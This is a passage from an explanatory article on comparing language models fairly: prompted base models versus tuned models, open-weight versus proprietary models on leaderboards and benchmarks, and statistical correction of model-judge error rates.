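The best scores on this test were close to the maximum, so it could show little difference between strong models. GPT-4 scored 4.79, only 0.05 above Llama 2 70B with URIAL, but the two were later almost two points apart on MT-Bench, which has a scale about twice as long. The prompt also includes rules about structure, detail and an engaging tone, which are close to three of the qualities the judge scored. AI2's code repository for the project has results on AlpacaEval prompts alone, where Mistral with URIAL nearly loses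 its lead over the tuned model. It was more helpful on 31.9% of prompts and less helpful on 29.2%.

Lin and colleagues did not recommend dropping training everywhere. They expected that coding, mathematics and work with agents might still need it.

### The second turn

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models with their tuned versions on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the answers to 80 requests and their follow-ups from 1 to 10. Five of the pairs show the range:

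| Model | First turn, URIAL / tuned | Second turn, URIAL / tuned | Average, URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

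The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. Its mean lead was 0.84 points on the first turn and 2.04 on the second, so scoring only first answers understates the gap. On the first turn alone, the prompted version scored higher in two pairs, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, the same two for which Lin and colleagues reported a win. Their only evidence on later turns was a single printed conversation.

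The second turn can't explain everything, because the other seven pairs favour the tuned model on the first turn too. Part of the explanation is that the tuned models got better. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score rose by only 0.10 with URIAL but by 1.59 for the tuned version. From Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, it fell from 7.49 to 6.99 with URIAL and rose from 7.31 to 8.06 for the tuned version. The prompt had matched the tuned models of 2023, some of which were weak. Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason, that URIAL's examples may suit the older models its designers tried them on.

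The narrow first-turn win for Llama 2 70B is also uncertain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on MT-Bench in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* URIAL scored 6.34 on the first turn and 5.34 on average, while the tuned model scored 6.65 and 6.31. All four scores are lower than in Zhao and colleagues' results, perhaps because of a different judge or because Huang and colleagues compressed the 70B model to save memory.

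### Sampling settings

A base model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, including bad ones. At a high temperature it sometimes picks an unlikely token and then continues from the mistake. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which avoids such mistakes but can make it repeat the same text over and over. Lin and colleagues used temperature zero and discouraged repetition with a penalty that lowered the probability of tokens a base model had already used. MT-Bench's standard settings vary the temperature by topic and have no such penalty.

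Zhao and colleagues tested how much of URIAL's success came from these settings. With them, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The prompt therefore added about 0.4 points, but anyone who compared URIAL with a base model at a high temperature would have attributed a much larger gain to it. The tuned model scored about the same under every setting, so a poor choice of settings lowers only the base model's score and makes that model look worse than it is.

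The settings were not enough on AlpacaEval, however, where the same base model had a length-controlled win rate of only 2.9% without examples. Three random examples from SkillMix, a set of questions and answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, raised it to 12.5%. One possible reason is that an adequate answer gets a decent score on MT-Bench but still loses to GPT-4 Turbo's answer on AlpacaEval.

### Which part of the prompt matters

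The written rules add little once the prompt includes examples. Zhao and colleagues removed the rules and saw no clear change on either turn. Huang and colleagues removed different parts of the prompt and tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 200 of Lin and colleagues' prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The 70B model scored 4.83 with the full prompt, 4.79 without the rules, and 3.81 without the examples. It scored 2.98 with only the headings that mark the question and the answer. In every version of the prompt, the 7B model with examples scored higher than the 70B model without them.

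Prompts for base models can also fail in odd ways. When Huang and colleagues gave the 70B model the rules without the examples or the usual formatting marks, it responded to 161 of the 200 prompts by repeating "Query:" instead of answering. The same setup worked for the two smaller models.

To find out what the model takes from the examples, Zhao and colleagues scrambled them. These are first-turn MT-Bench scores:

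| Content of the three examples | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with the right answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with answers from the same kind of task | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers from another kind of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |

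(The score without examples differs slightly from the 6.61 above, probably because GPT-4's ratings vary between runs.) Nearly all the benefit of the examples comes from their answers, since removing the questions barely lowers the score. Matching a question with the answer to a different one also lowers the score only a little, as long as the answer has the right style for the task, such as code for a coding question. If the style is wrong too, the score is much lower than with no examples.

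A single sentence in the prompt can also change the scores. Huang and colleagues replaced URIAL's three answers with new ones from GPT-4. On harmful requests, the safety score of the 7B model fell from 4.97 to 3.50 and that of the 13B model from 4.95 to 3.84, while the 70B model's score hardly changed. GPT-4's answer about the thieving friend advised against revenge but never refused outright. Adding "However, I cannot assist with that request" raised the smaller models' scores to 3.88 and 4.36. The 13B and 70B models would thus tie on safety with URIAL's answers but differ by more than a point with GPT-4's unedited answers.

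Part of the second-turn loss also comes from the examples, which each end after one answer. Adding more single-turn examples lowered the second-turn score further. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each example, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Their best prompt, which added three more two-turn examples, reached 6.71. The tuned model scored 7.73, so better examples closed nearly 60% of the gap. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the best prompt closed a little under half of its gap.

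### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both models need the same test prompts, the same number of turns and the same judge. Each should have the prompt and sampling settings that suit it, because someone choosing between them would use them that way. Imposing the same prompt and settings on both would not be neutral. Giving the URIAL prompt to the tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 lowered its score from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. The evaluator should also report the base model's score with the same settings but without the examples, to show how much the prompt contributes.

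The examples in a prompt have to be chosen without using scores from the test. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates and kept the ones that most improved the MT-Bench score. Adding three of these to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, fairly close to the tuned model's 8.27. On AlpacaEval, which was not used in the search, the same additions raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%, while ten random SkillMix examples reached 15.1%. Much of the MT-Bench gain was therefore probably specific to that benchmark.

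The number of examples matters most when comparing prompting and training as methods. Official tuned models have learned from far more data than fits in a prompt, so their lead is weak evidence that training is the better method. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained the base models on the same SkillMix examples they put in the prompt. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to catch up with the best prompt. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while training kept improving with more. Training was also clearly better on the second turn, even though every training example had only one turn.

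Changing the metric from a quality rating to code checks gives the least favourable result for URIAL. Huang and colleagues ran Llama 2 on IFEval and averaged its four scores:

| Llama 2 | No added prompt | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 41.5 |
| 13B | 30.0 | 25.0 | 44.3 |
| 70B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

The prompt that improved the quality ratings so much did not improve the largest model's compliance with constraints, and it made the smaller models comply less. This may be because a greeting, a numbered list and a closing offer of help often break a constraint on format or length.

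A few good examples therefore make a base model a much better assistant on three tests with model judges, but not on IFEval. They can replace the maker's training only for first answers, and only for few pairs of models. In longer conversations, the tuned model did better in every pair that Zhao and colleagues tested, although better examples would narrow the gap.

### Later models

The most direct retest on newer models is by Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*. They used Lin and colleagues' own test set, again with a GPT-4 judge, so neither the test prompts nor the second turn can account for a different verdict. These averages leave out safety:

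| Model | No examples | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL nearly tied with the tuned EuroLLM 9B but clearly lost to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Ponce and Etchegoyhen think this difference may arise because Llama's makers also trained it on preferences, while EuroLLM's did not. With 12 examples instead of three, the gap for Llama shrank from 0.76 to 0.48, and EuroLLM moved slightly ahead of its tuned version. With three examples, EuroLLM's gap was much wider in French (0.32) and Spanish (0.36) than in English (0.02), while Llama's was no wider in those languages than in English.

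The averages also hide some complete failures. With URIAL, 13.4% of Llama 3.2 1B's outputs either never ended or contained code nobody had asked for. A user would probably mind these failures more than a slightly shallower answer.

Other papers from 2025 again tested models from 2023. *RIDE* (2025) restyled the examples, and base Mistral 7B v0.1 then beat its tuned version on three datasets, but URIAL had already beaten that version in 2023. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found that Llama 2 7B with URIAL still scored lower on helpfulness than the tuned model on open-ended questions (4.00 against 4.78 on one set, 4.34 against 4.94 on another). With better-chosen examples and hints about what the answer should contain, the base model's answers resembled the tuned model's as closely as the tuned model's answers resembled one another. The base model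 can evidently produce such answers, but users would have to know the answer already to supply the hints.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the leading models of late 2026. Their makers generally don't offer the base versions to the public, and Zhao and colleagues could test the base version of GPT-4 only through an OpenAI research programme. The results above therefore cover only models from 2023 and 2024.

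Researchers in 2026 still compare base and tuned models for other purposes, and they face the same problem of how to prompt each one. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 such pairs. The probability that its base models gave to the valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10% when a plainer ending replaced the prompt's structured one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B writes gibberish when the prompt uses the tuned version's chat format. The study gave each version its own format, and acknowledges that this mixes the effects of training and format. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the base model three worked examples and the tuned model none, so that the base model does not appear incapable of the task when it has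 only misunderstood the request.

Base models also differ in how well they respond without instruction tuning. According to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), Qwen3 base models already write well-organised numbered lists and keep to a persona, while Llama 3 base models often repeat generic definitions or echo the prompt. A prompt has much less to improve in Qwen3's responses, so a result for Llama 3 may not hold for Qwen3.

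## Open-weight and proprietary models on equal terms

Meta publishes both the base and tuned versions of Llama, so an evaluator can run them on the same machine with any settings. When comparing an open-weight model with a proprietary one, the evaluator controls nearly everything about the first but only what the service allows for the second. Some of these differences favour the proprietary model, and others favour the open-weight one.

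A service can replace the model behind a name without notice, which may raise or lower its score, while a downloaded model stays the same until someone changes the file. A published score may also belong to a model that nobody else can use. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version, according to a note in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can also change it, though this problem is milder. The 2025 rules of LMArena, as the Arena was then called, required such hosts to keep the model unchanged while it was on the ranking.

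A service may also place its own instructions before the evaluator's prompt. An instruction to write detailed, well-formatted answers would probably raise a model judge's ratings, while one to be brief could make the model miss a minimum word count. With open weights, the evaluator sees the whole prompt and chooses its template (the fixed wording and markers around each request), but an unsuitable template lowers the score. Arena's rules, published in April 2026, allow the provider of a public model to choose its system prompt. Voters then judge the model together with that prompt, which other users may not have.

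Some services fix or restrict the temperature. This can help the proprietary model if its maker picked a good setting, or hurt it if the evaluator tries many settings for the open-weight model and reports the best. Filters can also help or hurt a proprietary model compared with an open-weight model run without one. If a filter blocks the answer to an ordinary request, the model loses a point it might have earned. If it blocks the answer to a harmful request, a safety test may record a refusal even though the model itself would have complied.

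### Prompt templates and answer matching

Open weights give an evaluator access to the probability of every possible next token. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can therefore skip the written answer and count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. This takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but it can make a model look far worse than it is.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their wording, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer. Four of the models were open-weight (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and on the multiple-choice tests only these could be scored by token probability. A model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also compared the written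 answers of all seven models with the correct ones. For each scoring method, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under every template and averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of templates:

| Test | Token probabilities, four models | Model judge, same four | Model judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

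The first two columns of figures give the fair comparison. The figures in the last column are higher at least partly because the proprietary models are easy to tell from the open-weight ones. On ARC-Challenge, with the model judge, the three proprietary models averaged 94% to 96%, and the four open-weight models averaged 83% to 90%.

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8. An average of 0.92 would therefore result if 60% of the template pairs gave the same order and the rest differed by one such swap. Llama and Ministral averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, close enough to explain most of the swaps. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation was 0.50, so the order of the four models still depended a good deal on the template.

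Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of accuracy. When Gemma was scored this way on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28, compared with 0.005 when the judge scored its written answers. Someone who scored Gemma by token probability and GPT-4o-mini by its written answers could find a gap of anywhere from 4 to 69 points, but the gap was about 3 points when the judge scored both models.

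The scoring method can also distort a comparison between two open-weight models. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, averaged 37.1% and 61.3% under the older scoring method, a gap of 24 points. With the judge, they averaged 55.9% and 62.9%, a gap of 7 points.

A model judge isn't always necessary. On the mathematics test MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave almost the same stability as the judge (0.959 against 0.965). On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the older method counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the expected answer was "50 years". Replacing this method with the judge raised the correlation to 0.87. The paper gives the earlier correlation as 0.59 in one place and 0.40 in another.

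Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Their check with human annotators supports this more strongly for average scores than for individual answers. On 50 hard questions from GPQA Diamond, Gemma was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. The average stays fairly stable because many of the changes between templates cancel out.

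All six tests have known answers, and the judge was given the correct one, which made its task much easier than deciding whether a letter sounds apologetic. Some templates asked for a set phrase, such as "Option" followed by the choice, but a model that omitted the phrase could still be marked correct. On IFEval, the same omission would count as a failure. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust rigid matching when only the content of an answer matters, but not when the format is part of the instruction.

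### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers of both proprietary and open-weight models can also gain an advantage before release. The Arena lets developers test unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Developers saw the scores of these private versions but did not have to publish them, so they could release whichever version did best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, which is open-weight. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for vision. Google had 10 private versions, and academic labs had none. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena.

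Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of an Arena score after n votes is roughly 348/√n points. The highest of N such scores will on average exceed the true score by

inflation = eₙ × standard error

where eₙ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution: 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In points, this comes to:

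| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

With the Arena's top ten only about 15 points apart, luck alone could move a model several places.

The versions usually also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is σ, the top-scoring version's measured lead over the family's average is eₙ√(σ² + τ²), and a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead is luck. With 27 versions and σ and τ both at 10 points, the top-scoring version would lead the average by 28 points, 14 from luck and 14 from a real advantage with the Arena's voters.

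Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, to the Arena twice under different labels. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena correctly replied that the two Aya Vision 8B scores are within each other's margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from that error.

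The operators make a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 in the table, and ties would lower the table's figure further.

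Arena also argues that the bias vanishes as new votes come in, which is true, but it shrinks gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. An inflation of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 after 3,000 new votes and to under 3 after 9,000 new votes. The part of the advantage that reflects a better model remains, and Arena approves of this on the grounds that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for users who share the voters' preferences, but the comparison between developers still favours one that had 27 attempts over one that had a single attempt.

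LMArena has since changed its rules. In May 2025, it began to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The April 2026 rules drop that threshold, so any model tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" mark until it has enough new votes. A developer that publishes a score before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on the number of versions, for example three at a time, and for every score to be published, but the rules require neither.

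### Unequal access to data

Each comparison on the Arena sends a real user's prompt to the companies that run the two models. Developers that serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models. Developers whose models run on someone else's service, which is common for open-weight models, had to rely on published data or ask for 20% of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with more fully open licences received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%, but the two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call "open". The bigger difference is in how often visitors saw each model. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, and a model from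 the small company Reka in 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, whoever made them.

To estimate the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures in which Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70%. The model won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard prompts, respectively. Its scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues interpret the gain on Arena-Hard without a gain on MMLU as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the test rather than improving in general. But practice on real requests could make a model more useful without teaching it any facts. Arena objects that the judge was GPT-4o and the prompts were a fixed set of 500, so the gain with real voters could be different.

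The Arena also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, by Singh and colleagues' count, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retiring models can distort a ranking if the prompts change afterwards. In a simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. When D was retired before the second task became common, it ranked lower than if it had stayed, and the order of the remaining models changed too. Such a sharp reversal between tasks is unlikely in practice, but the share of prompts in languages other than English did rise from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. An open-weight model that was good at other languages but was retired early would not have benefited from this change.

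### Test set-up and reasoning effort

The software around a model can matter more than the choice between two leading models. An extreme case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of general problem-solving in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and must work out the rules. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses two set-ups. The standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long.

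The set-up can change which model leads. With the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that he quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With the adapted set-up, Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize lists Claude at 97.7%, presumably also with an adapted set-up.

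ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the fullest results, for the previous version of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Cost in thousands, standard | Cost in thousands, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
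| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard set-up but by only 3 in the adapted one. Maximum effort also cost the least in both, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves. Choosing low effort to save money would have produced the worst score at a higher cost.

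OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the standard set-up lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

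ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as the only one that treats all models alike. But a uniform interface can put some models at a disadvantage if they depend more than others on features it leaves out. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the older interface that ARC Prize used for OpenAI's model lacked features that Claude's already had. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard and adapted set-ups, but its overall list puts them in one column without labels. In that column, GPT-5.6 has 7.8% from the standard set-up and GPT-6 has 99.95% from an adapted one, an apparent gain of 92 points. When both models use the standard set-up, the gain is about 55 points.

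Playing puzzle games is very different from following instructions, and effects this large are unlikely on single short prompts. But the same mechanism could matter in long conversations. If the software drops the oldest messages, it may drop "from now on, answer in French", and the model then fails a requirement that is no longer in its input. A developer's own service may prevent this by summarizing earlier messages. Unless someone running an open-weight model builds an equivalent, the comparison will be between a complete product and a model without its supporting software.

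Limits on output length and computing also affect whether a comparison is fair. Where reasoning counts towards the maximum length, a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it starts its answer and get no credit, while one that answers immediately is unaffected. More computing can also raise a score, as when the December 2024 version of o3 went from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with 172 times as much computing. Comparing two models with the same number of tokens is different from comparing them with the same budget in dollars or the same named level of effort, and one company's "high" effort may not match another's.

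### Proprietary models as judges

A proprietary judge can change without notice, just as a tested model can. Suppose an evaluator scores model A in March and model B in June, and in between the provider updates the judge in a way that lowers its scores by three points. Model A then gains a three-point advantage over model B that has nothing to do with the quality of their answers. Rescoring a fixed sample of old answers with every new batch would reveal the change.

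Specifying a dated version of a model protects against unannounced updates. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in the AlignEval study, although the text dates the version 6 August 2024 and a figure caption gives 26 August. The provider can still withdraw a dated version. A benchmark can keep using a withdrawn model as a baseline, because its answers can be stored, but a withdrawn judge can't score a new model's answers. AlignEval avoids this problem because it needs only the judge's stored verdicts.

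Proprietary judges may also refuse to evaluate some answers. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models as judges, mostly on whether answers contained harmful or otherwise unwanted material. They had to exclude OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked too many of the inputs. GPT-4o and the Gemini models were not excluded but sometimes refused, as did the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Downloading a judge therefore removes the service's filter but not the model's trained tendency to refuse.

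A judge's refusals can bias a comparison if the evaluator drops the unscored answers. Suppose model A gives 20 harmful answers out of 100, model B gives 10 out of 100, and the judge refuses to score half of each model's harmful answers. The measured rates are then 10 out of 90 (11%) and 5 out of 95 (5%), so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 6. Counting every refusal as a harmful answer would give the correct rates in this example, but not if the judge also refused to score harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

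GPT-4o was the most accurate judge in the study, with an F1 of 0.96. Several open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters came close, as did the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. These are older models, and one person labelled all 534 test cases. The tasks were also simpler than most that involve judging instruction-following, where open-weight judges have been further behind proprietary ones.

Biskupski and Kleber also ran the 12 best judges five times at temperature zero. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of judge and prompt. Small open-weight models such as Gemma 2 9B were the most consistent, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B varied more, so consistency may depend more on a model's size than on whether its weights are open. Open weights have a clearer advantage in the long term, because another team can run the same judge years later.

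Open-weight judges aren't automatically cheaper than proprietary ones. Evaluating one model in Liu and colleagues' study took around 80 million tokens, which would cost $400 at an illustrative price of $5 per million and made some proprietary models too expensive to include. An open-weight judge has no per-token fee if the evaluator runs it, but it needs suitable hardware and time. Biskupski and Kleber dropped Phi-4 14B and two DeepSeek-R1 models because they were very slow and no more accurate than others of similar size. Among the proprietary judges, Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro, so testing judges on a few hundred labelled answers may save more money than generally preferring open-weight or proprietary models.

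## Correcting scores for judge error and reporting them

A few hundred human labels can help an evaluator choose a judge. They also show how often the judge errs in each direction, and the evaluator can use those two error rates to correct the judge's scores.

### The correction formula

Sensitivity is the share of compliant answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of non-compliant answers that it rejects. Every accepted answer is either a compliant one that the judge recognised or a violation that it missed, so

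observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is well known from medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Its raw score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

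The correction matters most when the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose that a judge catches most of model A's violations but only half of model B's, perhaps because B's are subtler:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 80% | 76% |
| Compliant answers the judge accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Violations the judge catches | 80% | 50% |
| Observed rate | 80.0% | 84.2% |
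| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 80% | 76% |
| Corrected with the average specificity (65%) | 75% | 82% |

The raw scores rank B, the worse model, above A. A's raw score is correct only by chance, because the judge wrongly accepts 4% of all of A's answers and wrongly rejects another 4%, so the errors cancel. B's raw score of 84.2% corrects to (0.842 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.342 / 0.45, or 76%.

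Averaging the judge's error rates over the two models saves labels but leaves the order wrong. If both corrections use the same rates, the difference between the corrected scores is

corrected gap = observed gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so applying the same correction to every score cannot change their order. Here it widens B's false lead from 4.2 points to 7.

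### A reversal on real questions

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct one. The answer key supplied the true labels. Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, was:

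| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so this time the reversal came mainly from a difference in sensitivity. The Gemma judge had the same problem, so a preference for its own model family can't be the cause. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates removed most of the false lead, but the 95% intervals were too wide to be useful (−63.5 to +52.8 with Mistral Large as the judge).

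On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%. Gemma 3 trailed by 4.6 points in Mistral Large's raw scores and by 8.9 after the shared correction, with an interval that excluded zero. Yet in the labelled sample, the judge's overall quality had not clearly differed between the models. Failing to find such a difference is therefore a poor reason to use the same correction for both models, at least when the models are close.

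Raw scores can also give the right gap between models by accident. On engineering questions, the Gemma judge's raw scores gave exactly the true gap of 1.2 points, because the judge underrated both models by about the same amount.

### When the judge is too weak to correct

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies errors in the observed rate more when the judge is weaker. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. At exactly 96% and 25%, J is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

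Correction doesn't help when a judge reports no violations, because the formula then gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, the judge found no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

The opposite problem arises when the feature being judged is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its specificity was 96.8%, so it would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. When the observed share of similar pairs was below 3.2%, the study set the corrected share to zero.

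### Combining human labels with judge labels

If people have to label a sample anyway, an evaluator could use only their verdicts and ignore the judge. But the sample is small, and it may happen to contain unusually easy or hard prompts. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the judge to adjust for that:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

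Suppose people accept 72% of 200 answers from model B. The judge accepts 82% of the same 200 answers and 84.2% of all B's answers, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. With λ = 0.62, the estimate rises to 72 + 0.62 × (84.2 − 82), or 73.4%. The judge's leniency raises both of its rates, so it mostly cancels in the difference between them.

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the expected error, which is roughly

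λ = true rate × (1 − true rate) × J / (observed rate × (1 − observed rate))

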